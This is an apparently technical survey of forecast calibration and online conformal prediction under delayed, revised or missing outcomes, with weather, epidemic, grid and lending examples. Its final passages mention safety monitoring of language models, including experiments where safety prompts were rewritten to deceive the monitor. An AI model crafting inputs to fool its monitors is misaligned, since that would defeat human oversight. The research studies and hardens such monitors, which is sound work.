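Even correct forecasts have correlated errors when they are made further ahead. Suppose a forecaster announces the chance of rain two days in advance. A sudden change in the weather on Tuesday will spoil both Sunday's forecast for Tuesday and Monday's forecast for Wednesday, because the forecaster made them before learning of the change.

In the repeating climate, the true probability of rain two days after a rainy day is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The errors of these two-day forecasts on neighbouring days have a correlation of about 0.49, so the variance of their sum over many days is nearly double what it would be if the errors were uncorrelated.

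| Days ahead | Correct forecast after rain | Variance compared with Σ p(1 − p) | 1,000 days count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 1.0 times | 1,000 |
| 2 | 82% | 2.0 times | 506 |
| 3 | 76% | 2.9 times | 344 |
| 7 | 60% | 5.9 times | 170 |
| very many | 50% | 9.0 times | 111 |

The last row is the constant 50% forecast again. It is correct for a day in the distant future, and it has the ninefold variance because it uses none of the recent weather.

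Diebold and colleagues suggest splitting the record. For forecasts two days ahead, the odd days form one series and the even days another. Within each series, the forecaster knows every outcome before making the next forecast, so the methods for one-day-ahead forecasts apply. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at or below 5%, the critic tests each series at 2.5% and rejects the forecasts if either series fails its test. Bröcker recommends the same approach but warns that it is conservative, meaning it rejects correct forecasts less than 5% of the time and may miss some real errors.

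Arnold and colleagues also split the record, but they bet separately on each series and average the capital. The critic can then no longer safely stop at any moment using the old threshold, because some bets are still undecided. *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023) gives an adjusted threshold for forecasts k steps ahead, which is the old one multiplied by e × ln k, where e is about 2.718. At the 5% level, the threshold rises from 20 to about 38 for forecasts two days ahead and 60 for three. In the German data, the tests were generally less powerful at these longer lead times, but the capital still reached about 100,000 for two-day-ahead rainfall forecasts in Mannheim, whose distributions were too narrow throughout the period.

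## Outcomes that arrive late or are never seen

An epidemiologist who forecasts weekly deaths four weeks ahead issues several forecasts before learning how the first one turned out. The forecast issued in week 1 is for week 5. If the count for week 5 arrives just before the epidemiologist issues a forecast that week, the forecasts in weeks 2, 3 and 4 had to be issued without it. The delay D is therefore three rounds, one less than the four-week lead time.

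Delay is measured in forecasting rounds rather than days. A five-day-ahead forecast has a delay of four rounds if the forecaster issues one every day, but only one round if they issue one every three days. The delay can also depend on the time of day. The wind and solar forecasts that Ding and colleagues used came out at noon for each hour of the next day. At noon, the forecaster knew that day's 10 a.m. outcome but not its 2 p.m. outcome, so the afternoon forecasts had a delay of one round.

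### Taking turns

The calibration theorems assume that the forecaster knows every past outcome, which isn't true when outcomes arrive D rounds late. The simplest fix is to run D + 1 separate copies of a forecasting method in rotation. With weekly forecasts and D = 3, the first copy forecasts weeks 1, 5, 9 and so on, and the second forecasts weeks 2, 6, 10 and so on. Each copy uses only its own forecasts and their outcomes, and its last outcome always arrives before its next forecast, so each copy has the ordinary forecasting problem, without delay, for a quarter of the rounds.

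The deterministic method of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues has a calibration distance of at most 2√n + 1 after n rounds. For 10,000 rounds in all, the copies give these bounds:

| Delay D | Copies | Rounds per copy | Bound per copy | Total | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 201 | 201 | 2.0% |
| 3 | 4 | 2,500 | 101 | 404 | 4.0% |
| 24 | 25 | 400 | 41 | 1,025 | 10.3% |

In general the total is 2√((D + 1)T) + D + 1, so four copies roughly double the error.

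We can add the copies' errors because calibration distance is the smallest total change that makes the forecasts perfectly calibrated. We can change each copy's forecasts by at most 101 in total so that its residuals sum to zero at every forecast value. The residuals still sum to zero at each value when we merge the four records, so a total change of at most 404 makes the whole record perfectly calibrated. The distance may be smaller, since one copy's errors can cancel another's.

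The ordinary calibration error of the combined forecasts is also at most the sum of the copies' errors, because the absolute value of a sum is never larger than the sum of the absolute values. With Hart's bound of n^(2/3) per copy, a delay of three rounds multiplies the total by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. But that bound holds only if the outcome doesn't depend on the current random draw of the forecast, and people have plenty of time to react to a forecast published four weeks ahead. The deterministic method's guarantee holds whether or not they react.

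### One tracker with late corrections

Taking turns wastes information, because each copy learns from only one outcome in D + 1. For prediction intervals, a forecaster can instead keep a single offset and correct it whenever a result arrives. Asch, Rossellini and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction*, prove that the miss rate of such a tracker differs from its target by at most

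(b + τη)/(ηT).

Here τ is the lead time in rounds, η is the step size, and both the outcomes and the original interval limits lie in a range of width b. The proof adds one step to the argument for the undelayed tracker. When the padding around the interval passes b, the interval is certain to contain the outcome. At most τ results from earlier intervals have yet to arrive at that point, and each raises the padding by less than η, so the padding never exceeds b + τη.

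The same argument works for the grid operator's upper limit, with the largest forecast error R in place of b. With R = 1 GW, η = 0.1 GW and 1,000 rounds, the bounds in percentage points are:

| Delay D | One tracker, late corrections | D + 1 trackers in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 4.4 |
| 24 | 3.5 | 27.5 |

In the earlier heatwave example, the tracker missed 23 times in a row before its limit was high enough. With a delay of three rounds, a single tracker misses 26 times, because three more heatwave days pass before the first miss affects a forecast. Four trackers used in turn miss 92 times, because each needs 23 misses of its own to raise its limit far enough.

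*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that the usual delayed version of adaptive conformal inference splits into τ interleaved sequences, where τ is the lead time, and that each sequence behaves like the undelayed method. For a 90% target and a step size of 0.005, a lead time of four raises the earlier bound on the coverage error from 181/T to 724/T, or 72 percentage points after 1,000 rounds.

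### Why the published rates differ

For MultiQT, which tracks m quantiles at once, Ding and colleagues bound the coverage error at each level under delay by

√(m(2D + 1)/T + 2Rm²/(ηdT)),

where d is again the distance from 0 or 1 of the closest level, and the hidden offsets start at zero. The part that depends on the delay is of order √((2D + 1)/T), which shrinks much more slowly than the 1/T in the weather paper.

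Some of the difference is notation. Asch and colleagues use the lead time τ = D + 1, so a four-week-ahead forecast has τ = 4 in their bound and D = 3 in Ding and colleagues' bound. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) also uses the letter D, but sets D = 1 when there is no delay.

The rates differ because of the number of quantiles. Corrections push a single offset back into a fixed band, so its average error shrinks like 1/T. Several offsets form a vector, and the proof for MultiQT guarantees only that a correction doesn't push the vector outward when it is far from zero. The correction may still push it sideways, which makes it slightly longer, as the diagonal of a rectangle is longer than its sides. The squared length can therefore grow by a fixed amount per round, so the length can grow like √T and the average error shrinks like 1/√T.

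Delay adds to this growth because each correction is D rounds old. The vector may have moved D steps in the meantime, so the correction may now point slightly outward. In the proof, this adds 2D times the fixed amount to the squared length, which gives the factor 2D + 1.

With realistic numbers, the delay D hardly affects the bound. For 23 levels from 1% to 99%, R = 1 and η = 0.1, the terms under the square root are 23(2D + 1)/T and about 1,058,000/T. Raising D from 0 to 3 increases the bound by less than 0.01%, but only because the second term already makes the bound so weak.

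### Old feedback in a changing world

The long-run bounds hold for every sequence, but a late correction may fit conditions that have already passed. El Halabi and Brandt study this in a model where a hidden environment changes over time in a statistically stable way, and each environment has an ideal level for the intervals. They bound the average squared gap between the probability of a miss and its target. The bound depends on how far the ideal level typically moves during the lead time. If a longer lead time makes the level move four times as far, the best step size doubles and the bound approximately doubles.

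They also compare the lead time with the memory of the forecast errors, which is the time it takes for the correlation between errors to fall to about 37%. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.95, the memory is about 20 steps, and errors ten steps apart still have a correlation of 0.60. If neighbouring errors have a correlation of 0.6, the memory is about two steps and the correlation at ten steps is only 0.006, so the forecaster can learn almost nothing about the current error from feedback that is ten steps old.

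In simulations of 7,000 steps with lead times from 1 to 40, the ratio of lead time to memory explained the quality of the intervals much better than lead time alone when the errors themselves were correlated. The ratio was less informative when only the volatility of the errors persisted or when the process switched between regimes.

### Five-day weather forecasts

Asch and colleagues tested delayed corrections on three weather models: GenCast from Google DeepMind, AIFS-ENS from the European weather centre ECMWF, and NeuralGCM from Google Research, which combines machine learning with a physics-based core. Each model produces an ensemble of 25 to 56 possible futures. The raw 90% interval runs from the ensemble's 5th to its 95th percentile.

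They calibrated initially on forecasts from 2021 and evaluated forecasts of near-surface temperature and 12-hour precipitation from 2022 to 2024. They corrected every grid point separately. To make one step size suit all climates, they adjusted which quantile of the past year's errors set the padding, as Gibbs and Candès do, instead of adjusting the padding directly in degrees or millimetres.

At a lead time of five days, most of the raw ensembles covered too few outcomes. After correction, average coverage was almost exactly the 90% target. The method also reached its other coverage targets and worked at lead times from 1 to 15 days. Coverage took days to come within one percentage point of the target and about a month to come within 0.1 points. These figures must be averages over many places, because coverage calculated from 30 forecasts for a single place can change only in steps of about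 three points. A standard statistical correction, refitted to the most recent 30 days, also improved coverage but missed the targets by more.

The continuous ranked probability score, which penalizes both vagueness and inaccuracy, stayed almost unchanged, which suggests that wider intervals alone didn't produce these results. The results for AIFS-ENS are weaker evidence because its developers had fine-tuned it on data from 2021 to 2023, which overlapped with most of its test period.

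The intervals did worse on extreme days, when the outcome exceeded the 95th percentile for that place and date. The correction improved coverage of extreme temperatures but barely helped with extreme precipitation. The long-run guarantee doesn't apply to extreme days alone, because the outcome determines which days count as extreme. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can have low coverage on these days. For example, a forecaster who knows only the local climate would give the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile every day and cover none of the extreme days. Low coverage on extreme days still matters to people preparing for floods.

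### Delays that vary

A doctor who predicts whether patients have a disease may learn the answer at a follow-up visit, and different patients return at different times. Having copies of a forecasting algorithm take turns would require enough copies to cover the longest delay. Farina and Perdomo (2026) give a method that handles unknown and varying delays in *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration*, and they describe their guarantee of multicalibration under delay as the first.

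Their method generalizes K29 by replacing Skeptic with an online learner. Before each forecast, the learner proposes a test function that the forecasts so far seem to fail, and Forecaster chooses a forecast, at random if necessary, on which that test gains almost nothing. The learner's regret limits how much more any fixed test on the list could have gained than the proposed tests did, so no test on the list gains much more than the regret.

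Delay affects only the learner. Forecaster needs a proposed test for today but doesn't need yesterday's outcome, so any online learner with low regret under delay will do. For tests that are weighted combinations of fixed features, the resulting error is of order

√(T + Σ_t d_t),

where d_t is 1 if the outcome arrives before the next forecast. The bound depends on the total of the delays, not the longest one. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 patients have d_t = 1 and the other 1,000 have d_t = 100. The bound is then about 345, ignoring constants, while taking turns with 100 copies would give 1,000.

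### Provisional figures

Sometimes an outcome arrives quickly but changes later. Operators of European electricity grids publish a provisional figure for each day's demand soon afterwards and a settled one months later. In *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) compared the two figures in seven zones. They combined the official day-ahead forecast with two corrected versions of it, weighting each according to its past errors.

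When the system learned from provisional figures, it reduced the mean squared error measured against settled figures in only four of the seven zones. When it learned from settled figures, it reduced the error in all seven, even with a delay of 30 days. The provisional figures gave the corrections a shared bias, which no weighted average of the corrections could remove.

A coverage guarantee likewise applies only to the figures the forecaster learns from. Suppose provisional demand exceeds the base forecast by an amount spread evenly between 0 and 1 GW, and settled demand is always 0.2 GW higher than provisional demand. A tracker that targets 90% coverage and learns from provisional figures will end up adding about 0.9 GW to the base forecast. It will cover 90% of the provisional figures but only 70% of the settled ones, and more provisional data won't correct the shortfall. If the tracker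 instead waits 30 more rounds for each settled figure, the bound on its coverage error after 1,000 rounds rises from 1.1 to 4.1 percentage points, but that bound shrinks as the record grows.

### When the forecast decides what comes to light

A lender who refuses every applicant with a predicted default risk above 20% never learns whether those applicants would have repaid. Suppose 1,000 of them each had a forecast of 30%. Their residuals (outcome minus forecast) would sum to −300 if none would have defaulted and +700 if all would have. The lender's records are identical in both cases, so the lender cannot show that any method is calibrated for these applicants without making further assumptions or accepting some of them at random.

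Missing outcomes also make forecasts that are too high harder to correct than forecasts that are too low. If the forecasts understate a group's default risk, the lender grants the loans, sees the defaults and corrects the forecasts. If they overstate the risk, the lender refuses the loans and may never discover the mistake.

The lender can require calibration only for forecasts of 20% or below, where it eventually sees every outcome. But a forecaster can then pass every test by forecasting 30% for everyone.

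In some problems, the selected cases are the ones that matter. *Feedback-Enhanced Online Multiple Testing with Applications to Conformal Selection* (Lu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a clinic that selects patients likely to have diabetes and wants at most 10% of its selections to be wrong on average. Standard methods give the clinic an error budget of 0.1 for each patient selected, and every new decision uses up part of it. If the clinic later confirms that a selected patient has diabetes, the paper's method returns the part used on that patient. Suppose 20 selections have given the clinic a budget of 2, of which it has used 1.9. If 0.6 of that was used on patients with confirmed diabetes, the remaining budget rises from 0.1 to 0.7, so the clinic can select more readily. The method also works when confirmations arrive late, but it needs valid p-values for the patients without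 diabetes, and its strictest guarantee requires these to be independent of all the other p-values.

### Random acceptances

The lender can learn about applicants it would otherwise refuse by accepting a few at random. Suppose it gives each of the 1,000 a 5% chance of a loan, lends to 50 of them, and 20 default. Each borrower represents 20 applicants, so the estimated default rate for all 1,000 is 40%, with a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

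Farina and Perdomo use the same idea to guarantee multicalibration over all T rounds, including those whose outcomes stay hidden. In a random fraction γ of rounds, Forecaster issues a forecast that is certain to reveal the outcome, such as a very low default risk. The learner gives each of these outcomes a weight of 1/γ and ignores all the others. Raising γ increases the error from deliberately false forecasts, which is at most γT if each round's weighted residual is at most 1, but reduces the error from the large weights, which is of order √T/γ. Setting γ = T^(−1/4) balances the two and gives a total error of order T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors.

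| Rounds | Exploratory forecasts | Error per round | Error per round if every outcome is visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 3.2% | 3.2% | 0.1% |

The error columns ignore constants and logarithms. The theorem also assumes that Nature fixes each outcome before Forecaster chooses the forecast. That assumption fails if the forecast determines the interest rate and a higher rate makes default more likely, so the theorem doesn't cover forecasts that affect both whether an outcome is seen and what it is.

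### Prediction sets with partial feedback

Prediction sets can also hide outcomes. *Stochastic Online Conformal Prediction with Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2024) gives the example of a search system whose users can point out the right document only if it is in the set returned. The learner gets even less feedback in *Efficient Online Set-valued Classification with Bandit Feedback* (Wang and Qiao, 2024), where it picks one label and finds out only whether that label was correct. Ge and colleagues prove that their method's regret relative to the best threshold grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, while Wang and Qiao aim for the right coverage within each class. Both results assume independent draws from one distribution.

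*Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* drops that assumption and lets outcomes depend on past sets. The method chooses at random from a finite list of thresholds, giving higher probability to those with low estimated losses. With a 90% target, the loss is 0.91 for a miss and 0.19 for a hit, apart from a small term that rewards smaller sets. The list includes the set of all labels, which never misses. Each miss adds 0.72 more loss than that set would have, so a forecaster with low regret can't miss often. The guarantee limits misses but doesn't prevent the sets from being too large.

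Even a miss provides some information, because every smaller set would also have missed, and the method uses this to learn faster. In experiments on classification and regression, with both stable and changing data, it approached its target coverage with sets of moderate size. It performed about as well as an earlier method that receives every label.

Feedback can also disappear for reasons unrelated to the forecast. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* (2026) considers forecasters who can track only a limited number of pending outcomes. If they can track only one, the problem includes the case where each outcome either arrives immediately or is lost.

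*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies the hardest version of this problem. In each round the forecaster either announces a prediction set or asks for the true label, but never both, so no announced set is checked against the true label. This can happen in safety monitoring for language models, where a cheap monitor handles most inputs and passes a few to a human.

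The method queries the label in a randomly chosen fraction T^(−1/3) of rounds and uses those labels to estimate how every threshold would have performed. A threshold's reward is 0 when its set misses the label and between β and 1 when its set contains it, with larger rewards for tighter thresholds. The set of all labels always gets a reward of β, so if the forecaster's expected regret is R, its expected total reward is at least βT − R. The reward in any round is at most 1, so the expected number of covered rounds is also at least βT − R. Query rounds count as misses.

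For M thresholds, R is at most T^(2/3)(1 + 2√(ln M)). With 100 thresholds and a million rounds, the forecaster asks for about 10,000 labels and R is at most about 52,900. Setting β = 0.9 then guarantees expected coverage of at least 84.7%, and a 90% guarantee requires β = 0.953. After 1,000 rounds, expected coverage could be as much as 53 percentage points below β, so the guarantee is very weak for short records.

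The theorem assumes that the whole data stream is fixed in advance, possibly by an adversary. In experiments with shifting data and with safety prompts rewritten to deceive the monitor, coverage was sometimes well above the guaranteed minimum, but the sets were larger as a result. Skalse and colleagues therefore added a version that lowers β when the estimated coverage is higher than necessary. They also prove that a better rule for choosing when to ask can't improve the guarantee for the worst possible stream, although it may help when the data have a pattern to exploit.
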